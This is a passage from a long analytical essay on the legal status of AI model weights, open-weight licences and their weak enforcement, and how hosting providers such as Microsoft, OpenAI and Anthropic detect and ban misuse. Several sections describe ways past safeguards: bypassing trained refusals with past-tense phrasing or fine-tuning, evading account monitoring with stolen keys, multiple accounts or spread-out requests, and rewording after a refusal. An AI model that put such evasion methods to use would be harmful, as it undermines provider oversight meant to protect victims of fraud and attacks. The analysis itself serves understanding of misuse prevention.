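OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019 but kept back GPT-3 seven months later. GPT-3 was good enough to sell and had cost far more to train, which is a more likely explanation for the difference than the law alone or OpenAI's turn towards profit. Copyright in the weights was equally doubtful for both models, and OpenAI had set up its profit-making arm in March 2019, before it published the full GPT-2. Weak legal protection matters more when a company has something that rivals would pay for.

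Meta took a different approach in May 2022, when it offered researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model the same size as GPT-3, along with the training code and a logbook of the training process. Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, explains that Meta limited access to academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Meta shared the weights despite the same uncertainty about copyright, but it earned its money from advertising and was not selling access to a language model, so it had less to lose if someone copied one.

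Suppose that copyright had protected weights in 2020 as firmly as it protects object code. OpenAI's worry about misuse would have been much the same. Someone who is willing to commit fraud will probably ignore a licence too, and OpenAI would still have been unable to see what that person was doing. (Giansiracusa doubted that hosting helped much with disinformation anyway, because GPT-3's text was already so cheap and policing its users would be as difficult as moderating social media.)

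GPT-3 would still have been too large for small businesses to run themselves, which is a good reason to offer an API. Its size is a poor reason to withhold the weights, because a company can host a model and also publish its weights.

Firm copyright in the weights might have made a difference to OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI had published GPT-3, a cloud company could have sold access to it for less, having paid nothing to train it. With a copyright like Autodesk's, OpenAI could have allowed research, forbidden competing services, and enforced that rule even against a company that got the file from someone else. It might also have sold copies to the few companies able to run them. Most likely, OpenAI would have offered the same API alongside some licensed copies. This fits the earlier history of software, which moved to hosting even though copyright already covered it.

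The production review suggests that OpenAI was sincerely concerned about misuse, or at least cared about its reputation. Reviews take staff time and mean turning away paying customers, and OpenAI could have kept its weights secret without them.

Other precautions are weaker evidence of motive. Shevlane advises developers to keep the model and training code private, secure their servers and limit queries, and lawyers give them roughly the same advice for protecting a trade secret.

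The law seems to explain why OpenAI continued hosting better than why it started. A company that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but it cannot make published weights secret again. The more a model earns, the more the company gives up by publishing. Firm copyright protection would reduce that loss, because the company could still enforce its rights after publication. But it would not bring back the copies, so a developer worried about misuse would still hesitate to publish.

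### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI a year earlier. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. GeekWire explained that other companies could still use the API, but only Microsoft would have access to GPT-3's code and underlying advances. Neither company's announcement mentioned the weights, but Giansiracusa wrote that Microsoft had received the neural network itself, including the values of all its parameters.

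Later agreements were more explicit. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, and its rights to models and products ran until 2032. Fortune (2025) noted that this covered production models but not those meant only for research. An amendment that Microsoft announced in April 2026 kept the 2032 date but made the licence non-exclusive.

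This kind of sharing does not depend on copyright. A confidentiality agreement can keep the weights a trade secret, and it is practical with one large partner that has its own reasons to guard the file, much as it was for the computer manufacturers of the 1950s. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) gave ordinary customers a non-exclusive right "to access and use the Services", but no copy of the model.

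Microsoft then offered businesses access to GPT-3 from its own cloud through its *New Azure OpenAI Service*, with safeguards against harmful use. The weights were still secret, but a second company now had to decide which customers to accept and what to monitor. Dobler (2026) reported in November, in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, that Microsoft planned to license the weights of its own MAI models to companies, on condition that they run only in Microsoft's cloud.

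The 2020 licence revived the complaints about openness. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should be renamed "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, defended the company, arguing that it had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories.

### OpenAI's account to the US government

In 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, asked for comments on powerful models whose weights are widely available. OpenAI (2024) replied with a short history of its decisions. It wrote that it had tried a staged release with GPT-2 and felt confident enough to publish the full weights when it "did not observe significant misuse effects". This account simplified the events of 2019, when OpenAI first withheld the model and adopted staged release three months later. It also did not mention how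 little OpenAI could observe once people had the weights.

On GPT-3, OpenAI quoted its earlier statements about revenue and misuse but left out the model's size and running cost. It also made a newer argument, that hosting had let it and Microsoft disrupt state-linked hackers who could otherwise have run the models on their own hardware.

OpenAI told the agency that publishing weights and offering access through an API both had a place, and that published weights help academic research and let people run models locally. For models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, it recommended that developers assess the risk of catastrophe before either kind of release. It said developers who planned to publish the weights should also test the ways a malicious user might modify the model, such as fine-tuning.

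OpenAI listed commercial reasons why other companies publish their weights, including brand, recruiting and the chance to attract outside developers, but it again did not mention copyright or trade secrets.

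## Published weights under use restrictions, from 2022

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights partly to control how people used the model. From 2022, several other developers published their weights but tried to keep some control through licences that listed forbidden uses. They presented these terms to governments as a safeguard. When the NTIA asked about published models in 2024, Meta replied that its Llama 2 use policy prohibited specific high-risk uses, and the agency's report considered having a government body approve licences before developers release weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024) recount this exchange in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and argue that developers would struggle to enforce most such terms in court.

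### How a restriction is supposed to travel

Under OpenRAIL, the open version of the Responsible AI License (RAIL), anyone may download, change and share a model, but not use it for anything on a list of forbidden purposes. The research project BigScience used a RAIL for its language model BLOOM, and Stable Diffusion came with one in August 2022. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice, for example. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 also forbids using the model to create or spread "verifiably false information" in order to harm others.

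Suppose Ana downloads Stable Diffusion 2 and gives a copy to Ben, who gives one to Carla. Carla uses it to fake a photograph of a colleague taking a bribe. She has had no dealings with the developer, Stability AI, so the licence's use restrictions have to reach her through Ana and Ben. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that licences written for AI models commonly require anyone who builds on the model to include the original terms, even if their own code has a different licence. Ana should therefore include the restrictions with Ben's copy, and Ben should include them with Carla's.

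The design resembles copyleft and also relies on copyright. If Stability AI owns a copyright in the weights, Carla may copy the file only on the licence's terms, and if Ben forgets to pass them on, she has no permission to copy it. Without a copyright, the restriction binds Carla only if Ben got her to agree to it, and perhaps only Ben could enforce that promise.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. As with OPT-175B the year before, it offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and it did not allow commercial use. Within weeks, people could download copies online without applying to Meta or accepting its terms.

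In March 2023, Meta sent a notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. The law lets a copyright owner notify a website that it is hosting an infringing copy, and the site normally removes the copy to avoid liability. The person who posted it can contest the notice, and the site can then restore the copy unless the owner goes to court. Henderson and Lemley report that people began to contest Meta's notices while the model kept spreading, and that Meta eventually gave up.

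Meta claimed a copyright in the weights when it sent the notices, but it never had to prove that it had one. Its backing down is weak evidence that the claim was bad, because winning in court could not have retrieved the copies and losing could have established that anyone was free to copy the weights of any model. Trade secret law could offer little protection once the file was so easy to find.

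Meta had previously restricted who could have its model weights, but in July 2023 it published Llama 2 under a licence that anyone could accept. The licence's use policy instead restricted what people could do with the weights. Among other things, it prohibited breaking the law, harassing people and practising a profession such as medicine without authorisation.

### Why weights may have no copyright

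Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, begin with human authorship. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a person is the author of material made with AI only if they had "creative control" over the work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. Someone who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style chooses the subject and style, but the system determines the rhymes and words. The Office compared such requests to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist.

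The same reasoning may apply to training. A developer that wants a model with a particular political outlook collects texts that express it and trains the model until its answers fit. Staff choose the texts and judge the results, but the training calculation sets the billions of weights. In Henderson and Lemley's view, the developer's control over those weights is at least as remote as a user's control over the words of the poem.

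A second objection is that weights are functional. American copyright does not extend to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however someone writes it down. Weights have no obvious purpose except to determine how a computer turns an input into an output. But programs are functional too, and copying a whole program is infringement, as *Apple v. Franklin* confirmed for object code. The cases that denied protection to functional parts of software generally involved a rival who had copied one part, such as an interface, and written the rest from scratch, whereas someone who downloads weights copies the entire file.

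Henderson and Lemley reply that object code, unlike weights, translates something a human wrote. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument from function depend heavily on the argument from authorship. A court that accepted the developer as the author of the weights might see their function as a smaller obstacle to protection.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by claiming copyright in its training data. US law protects a creative selection of existing material, even if the person selecting it does not own the individual items. It does not protect effort alone, and in 1991 the Supreme Court refused copyright to an ordinary telephone directory. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge, automatically collected set of web pages, and filter it with software. Taking whatever is available online is not a creative selection, though deliberate decisions about particular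 sources might be. Even if the dataset were protected, its copyright would cover the weights only if they were substantially similar to it, and a file of decimal numbers has little resemblance to a collection of web pages.

Henderson and Lemley also consider the possibility that a developer could write its own text, train the model to memorise it, and claim copyright in the copy inside the weights. They doubt that any company would try this while authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their works.

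Copyright probably does cover the code that runs a model, but people can usually load the same weights with other software.

### The case for protection

Before and during training, developers design the model's structure, choose and clean the data, and keep adjusting the process until the model behaves as they want. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that this high-level control is enough for authorship.

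Photography offers some support for treating weights as the work of the people who trained the model. A photographer does not place each speck of an image, yet in 1884 the US Supreme Court accepted a studio portrait as the photographer's work because he had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. But a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look, whereas nobody can foresee the values of the weights, and the people who trained the model cannot interpret most of them afterwards. Engineers can now precisely edit some of a model's behaviours, which would give them a better claim, but probably only to the weights they edited.

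According to the blog post, the functional nature of weights is a greater obstacle to copyright protection. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression dictated by its technical function is not original, and a weight can be expressed only as its numerical value.

The EU's database right is more promising, according to the post, because it protects investment and does not require creativity. It belongs to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. It lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment in the contents can start a new term. The owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents. If the right covered weights, a developer could use it against Carla without showing that she had agreed to anything, and perhaps also against people who distribute fine-tuned versions.

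A database must consist of independent items that people can access individually. Software can find the millionth number in a weights file, but that number means nothing on its own. The post relies on a case about a topographical map, in which the Court of Justice took a broad view and asked whether the extracted material had value for anyone interested in it. The comparison seems weak, because a cyclist can use the location of one path from a map, but it is hard to think of anyone who could use a single weight.

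Investment is a further problem because the Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating it, and training looks like creation. The post suggests that the numbers already exist in some form in the training data, so training only collects and organises them. A court could accept this, but it would have to stretch the ordinary meaning of "collect". The right is also open only to individuals and companies based in the EU, so Meta's American parent company could not rely on it.

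*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, published in 2026, found "no settled precedent" on copyright in model weights.

### Conditions and covenants

Even if a court recognised copyright in Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI would have to show that Carla's fake photograph infringed it. American courts distinguish licence conditions from covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. Breaking a covenant, which is a separate promise, gives the owner only a contract claim.

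In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions. Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, another appeals court looked for a connection between the broken term and the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

A term requiring Ben to include the licence whenever he distributes the model clearly has that connection. The connection is much less obvious for a ban on harmful falsehoods, which concerns what Carla does with the pictures. Copyright might therefore do more to keep the licence attached to the file than to stop the uses the licence forbids.

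### Contracts and federal copyright law

Without copyright, developers would have to rely mainly on contracts. Anyone who downloads Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official page has to click to accept the terms, and American courts generally enforce such agreements if the user had reasonable notice of them. But people often re-upload models with the terms altered or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a website that offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page.

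An otherwise valid contract can be unenforceable because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, sometimes even when the material has no copyright. Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and letting a company restrict their use through standard website terms would defeat that purpose.

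Federal courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the appeals court in Chicago upheld a ban on commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this decision.
- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius, which did not own the songs. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.
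- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected claims against a company that collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Alsup wrote that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of users.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that a term's purpose matters a great deal to whether courts will enforce it. Llama 2's licence forbade using the model or its output to improve other language models. They think such a term is especially likely to fail, because it comes close to copyright's control over new works based on old ones and restricts competition. More courts might enforce a ban on commercial use, since it resembles a promise to pay, which courts often enforce.

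Bans on harmful use are more likely to be enforceable. A rule against impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, which copyright does not, and Alsup accepted that privacy laws fall outside the scope of copyright. Terms that are vague or in effect restrict copying would be harder to defend.

Even then, the contract would bind only the people who accepted it. An open-weight licence permits sharing, so Ana did nothing wrong by giving Ben the file. If Ana had broken a term, Stability AI would still have to show what loss the breach had caused it, and Carla's photograph hurts the colleague rather than the company.

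AI companies also have a tactical reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden that use. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly, it would help the website owners who want to sue it, and if it lost, it could strengthen preemption for everyone.

### Digital locks and hacking laws

The DMCA also prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. This gives developers little protection if the weights have no copyright, and a file that anyone can download has no access control to bypass. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that evading safeguards such as trained refusals does not count as circumvention under this law. That weakens any argument that refusals control access to copyrighted text a model has memorised. Refusals are also weak access controls because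 people can get past them by putting a request in the past tense, or can remove them by accident when they fine-tune a model for something harmless.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". For years many courts applied the second phrase to people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase's meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone entitled to access information does not commit this offence by misusing it.

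Henderson and Lemley give the example of a person who removes the filter from a downloaded image model and makes sexual images of someone without consent. The developer has already given that person the whole file, so they don't need to break into anything. Someone who uses code written by a model to attack a bank's computers may well violate the Act, but the crime is the attack itself, regardless of which model wrote the code.

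### Enforcement and compliance

At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its use restrictions, even though people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people, in breach of its terms. Providers of hosted models had at least closed accounts. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

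Public authorities can act against misuse of a model without relying on its licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images without consent. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not depend on who owned the weights or what terms the operators had accepted.

More evidence comes from the licences of ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada, took popular models from Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models. They searched programs on GitHub for the models' names and checked that the programs ran them. This gave them 6,999 models and about 136,000 software projects.

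In 35.5% of the links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Most of these conflicts involved a model under a licence written for AI models, such as OpenRAIL or Llama's, used in a project whose own licence allowed almost any use. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models kept a licence of the same type.

The figure of 35.5% depends on how the researchers interpreted the licences. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which do not cover AI licences properly, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of cases. Many of the projects also probably contain no weights. Their code names a model, and the user's computer downloads the file from Hugging Face, where the original terms may still appear. The study therefore shows how often restrictions disappear from a project's licence, but not how often people do what the restrictions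 forbid.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Licences written for AI models survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while 77.9% of those steps ended in a permissive licence. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that were built on StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 had dropped the model's restrictions.

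The increase from 0.4% to 4.2% does not mean that compliance improved, because the studies used different samples and methods. The later study covered only models whose developers name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It also relied on licence labels, which can be wrong. Still, both studies found that programmers usually drop the restrictions when they build a model into a product. The researchers think that programmers often choose a permissive licence because it is familiar and convenient.

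The 2025 study also briefly covered projects that use hosted models through an API, and 81.5% of them had permissive licences too. The missing use restrictions matter much less there, because the provider can refuse a request regardless of the project's licence. With downloaded weights, the licence may be the only notice of those restrictions that a user gets.

### How current licences differ

Most popular open-weight models now come with few legal restrictions on use. *Current Model Cards* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Only 21.2% had a use policy. This may be partly because the definition of open source does not allow a licence to exclude fields of activity, so a developer that wants to call its model open source cannot use the licence to prohibit surveillance, for example.

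| Models | Licence | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Meta's own | Part of the licence |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | RAIL | Part of the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own | In a separate policy that the models' documentation mentions |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0 | In a separate policy that the models' documentation does not mention |
| DeepSeek | Its own for some models, MIT for its distilled models | Attached to its own licence; distilled models also carry the terms of the models they build on |

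Alibaba's arrangement is probably the weakest of these. Apache 2.0 grants broad permission without conditions on use, and a policy on another website can hardly revoke that permission, especially if the user has never seen the policy.

Some developers have also removed individual restrictions. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using the model's output to improve other language models. Instead, it required developers who build new models on Llama to begin those models' names with "Llama". This requirement gives Meta publicity and, unlike a ban on fraud, is easy for outsiders to check.

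Businesses still have to read each licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 guide by the law firm Cooley, warns that custom licences may limit commercial use or the volume of use. It adds that the company running the model is responsible for monitoring its use. A developer that drops its use restrictions therefore gives up fairly little practical control.

### California's duty to revoke

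Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly instead of leaving the rules to companies. They acknowledge that the US Constitution's protection of free speech may stop legislators from banning some hateful or false statements that a private contract could forbid. California combined the two approaches in a statute that specifies what developers must put in their licences and when they must withdraw those licences.

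The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure identifying the provider and the system in the images, video and audio that the systems create. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep this feature working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks these rules faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day. Government lawyers can also seek a court order against a licensee that keeps using the system.

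The legislature postponed the rule from January to 2 August 2026, then amended it within two months of its taking effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September, removed the threshold of a million users and rewrote the duties concerning licensees. A California Legislature analysis written before the bill passed described it as cutting the deadline from 96 hours to 48.

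Unlike a duty under a private licence, a licensee's duty to stop under this approach comes from the statute, so it does not depend on whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights. But it is unclear whether Carla, who accepted no terms, would count as a licensee. The deadline also starts only when the provider learns of a change, and a provider cannot directly see what people change on their own computers. A developer that uses a permissive licence would have trouble complying, because such a licence does not require anyone to keep the disclosure. The law also does not require disclosures in text, so it would not affect the fifty emails that pose as a bank.

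A 2025 amendment took a different approach to published models by regulating the websites that offer their weights for download. From 1 January 2027, it was due to forbid these sites from knowingly offering a system that does not add the required disclosures. A site can remove such a model without proving that anyone owns it, but people who already have a copy can keep using it.

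## What a provider sees and stops when it hosts the model, from 2023

A developer that publishes its weights under a restrictive licence depends on users to follow it. If it hosts the model instead, it can look for misuse and cut off the people responsible. By early 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had found and cut off several government-linked hacking groups that had used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks.

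OpenAI told the NTIA that it could not have cut these groups off if it had released the weights widely. But a ban blocks access to only one company's models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that people who misuse AI may use different models at different points in an operation. A ban hurts hackers most when the hosted model is much better than anything they could download, as GPT-4 probably was at the time.

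### From sign-up to suspension

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit, gives one of the more detailed accounts of how a large provider polices its customers. It describes the safeguards on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers.

A new customer has to create an account, give an accurate name, location and contact details, accept Microsoft's terms, and meet its eligibility criteria for this service. They can then use an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers that the customer's software sends with each request to identify the account.

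These checks will not stop a determined criminal. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes propagandists who hid from the company by using foreign phone numbers, a series of accounts, and services that masked their location.

When a request reaches Azure, separate AI models called classifiers check both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade the severity of what they find as safe, low, medium or high. Fraud is not one of the four categories, so the fifty fake bank emails might well pass this filter, though the model could still refuse to write them. Microsoft's software also rewrites image prompts by default to make them safer, for example when a user asks for a picture of a public figure.

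The filter normally checks each part of an answer before the customer receives it. Customers who want faster answers can have the check run while the text is being sent, but a warning may then arrive after the harmful text. Customers can also adjust how strict the filter is, though only those Microsoft has approved get full control.

A second system looks for patterns over time. It considers, for example, how often an account's prompts and answers contain harmful material and how severe that material is. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days for this purpose. (Providers also look for distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers to train another model.)

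If these systems flag something, an authorised employee may read it and confirm or correct the classification. Reviewers can open only flagged material, and a team manager has to approve their access. Once reviewers have confirmed enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. A warning makes sense for business customers because the offender may be one user among thousands, and suspending the customer would cut off the rest.

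Anthropic follows broadly similar steps. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also gets leads from partners and public sources, and it shares some findings with governments. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. That number is hard to interpret because it may include accounts banned only because someone used Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve, and one person can open many accounts.

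### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even an excellent classifier flags far too many requests for human reviewers to read. In a hypothetical example, customers send a billion requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 990 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones, or roughly a thousand false alarms for every real case. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged request would need nearly 17,000 hours.

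Looking at whole accounts helps a great deal. Suppose the billion requests come from 10 million accounts that send 100 each, and 50 of these accounts belong to fraudsters who each send 20 harmful requests. If false alarms fall at random, the provider can avoid reviewing almost all of its innocent customers by reviewing an account only after it has drawn several flags.

| Flags before review | Innocent accounts under review | Fraudsters' accounts under review |
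|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 950,000 | 50 |
| 3 | About 1,500 | 50 |
| 5 | Probably none or one | 50 |

In practice, false alarms cluster on certain accounts. A nurse who asks about overdoses, or a novelist who writes about murder, will set off the classifier repeatedly. Some accounts with many flags are therefore innocent, and a person has to read the conversations to find out which. A fraudster can also spread the 1,000 harmful requests over 1,000 accounts. Each account would then have one flag at most and look like the 950,000 innocent ones, unless the provider linked the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or repeated prompts.

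The right number of flags also depends on how the provider responds to them. If the classifier wrongly blocks an answer, the nurse can rephrase the question. A mistaken suspension or police visit does much more harm, so the provider needs stronger evidence first.

### Operations that providers found

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Such reports cannot show what share of misuse a provider catches, because nobody knows how much it misses. Anthropic also warns that the cases it publishes are not typical. Published cases are more useful for judging how early a provider stepped in and what the users had done by then.

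Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a network of about 70 fake news websites, which the company traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write articles and to give real journalists' stories a political slant, which varied with the country and apparently with who was paying. Linked accounts on X, including more than 250 that posted comments, promoted the articles. Anthropic removed the account behind the network before the sites had built a real audience, making this one of the earlier interventions in the report.

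By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on websites the operators had registered months earlier, in mid-2025. The ban's effect is also hard to judge because, according to Anthropic, most such campaigns attract little genuine attention anyway. The company can see an operation while someone is preparing it on Claude, but has to rely on outside research to learn what happens after publication.

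Anthropic found another propaganda operation only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had been producing daily material for a local radio station, with contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. This operation did reach the public, since the station broadcast the material and local news outlets repeated it.

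Claude refused one of the user's requests, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, but it did not end the operation.

Hackers with stolen API keys were harder to stop in time. Anthropic describes several groups linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. One of the attackers used a victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another intrusion, an attacker used one stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts it connected to the group, but the attackers had already taken a lot of data, including more than a terabyte from one technology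 company.

A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month in 2026, using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' own. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

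Account history reveals much less in cases like these, because most of it comes from a legitimate business. Review can also be too slow. If someone can break in and copy a company's data within an afternoon, the provider has to block the requests as they arrive to protect that company. Banning the account the following week mainly protects other potential victims.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Months before a mass shooting in Canada, the provider detected a warning sign and banned the user, but did not tell the police. The German broadcaster DW reported that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life.

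OpenAI had banned the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, the company said it found the account through automated tools and human investigations aimed at misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered referring her to the police but decided against it.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer users only if their activity suggested "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the Canadian site Seek Your Sounds. The company judged that hers did not. It said it tries not to refer people too readily, partly because a police visit can be distressing.

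paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the shooter got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning, and that OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police had named her.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It then wrote to the Canadian government, promising to get better at recognising banned users, lower its threshold for referrals and set up direct contacts with the authorities. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, said the company would have referred the first account under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

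The automated screening and the human review both worked. If she had used a downloaded model, there would have been no account to flag. OpenAI went wrong in deciding what to do with the information and in failing to notice her return. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what the police would have found and done.

A lower threshold also has drawbacks. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or in distress, and very few of them go on to kill anyone. If OpenAI refers users more readily, the police will question harmless people more often, and people will have more reason not to confide in a chatbot. Giving the police better evidence with each referral might reduce these problems, but OpenAI can only pass on what the user typed.

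### Where the provider's view ends

A provider sometimes agrees to see less of a customer's activity through zero data retention, which means it does not store the customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Azure customers can apply for something close to this by asking Microsoft to turn off abuse monitoring. The option is for customers whose data is confidential or legally regulated and who are unlikely to misuse the service. They must meet extra criteria and state how they will use the service.

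The content filter is a separate system, so it can still block individual requests from such a customer. But Microsoft cannot look for a pattern of misuse over the past month, and it has no stored conversations to examine if something goes wrong. It relies instead on having chosen the customer carefully, which helps little if someone steals the customer's key. Criminals would presumably value a key to an unmonitored account most.

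When a customer resells access to a hosted model, the provider can see the prompts but not who wrote them. A start-up might sell a writing assistant built on the model to 20,000 users, whose requests all reach the provider under the start-up's account. If one user writes the bank emails, the provider may notice them without knowing who asked for them, and suspending the account would also cut off the other 19,999. Microsoft's code of conduct deals with this by making its customers responsible for detecting fraudulent users and limiting what people can ask for, so part of the oversight depends on how much effort the start-up makes.

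Illegal resellers make no such effort. Anthropic describes brokers who supply resellers with stolen keys and login tokens, which the resellers use up one after another. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another company's model, where Anthropic could not monitor them. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

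Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of harmless tasks. Henderson and Lemley ask how anyone could prevent a model from writing a phishing email that looks identical to a benign one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. Its operators asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks and arrange data for worksheets, as an ordinary office worker might. They also had it write and polish their work reports, which discussed how to keep the operation secure.

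Romance scams raise the same difficulty, because a flirtatious message is not suspicious in itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot. A provider can recognise a scheme like this only by looking at many messages together.

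Monitoring for abuse means keeping and examining the conversations of many innocent people, and data protection law limits this. EU law, for example, does not let a company keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Microsoft stores Azure customers' prompts in the region where they use the service, and for services in the European Economic Area, its reviewers are there too. Some customers may not have the legal right to let Microsoft examine their data for abuse, which is one reason it lets them turn monitoring off.

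Providers have looked for ways to study usage without having staff read through conversations. Anthropic has used two such techniques in its investigations. One, Clio, has an AI model summarise conversations without identifying details, groups similar summaries and gives analysts a description of each group. The other, hierarchical summarisation, condenses individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a purpose that isn't apparent from any single request.

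These methods should expose fewer private details to employees, and they let providers analyse far more conversations than people could read. They are better at finding a common pattern than a single dangerous user, whose conversations may not resemble anyone else's. To ban someone, the provider also has to trace the pattern back to an account and look more closely, so anyone who comes under suspicion has less privacy, including people who turn out to be innocent.

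### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen keys

Closing accounts does little to stop people who use stolen API keys. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using Azure customers' keys to make images that its rules prohibit, and it later found that the keys had been stolen. That December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the following February it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

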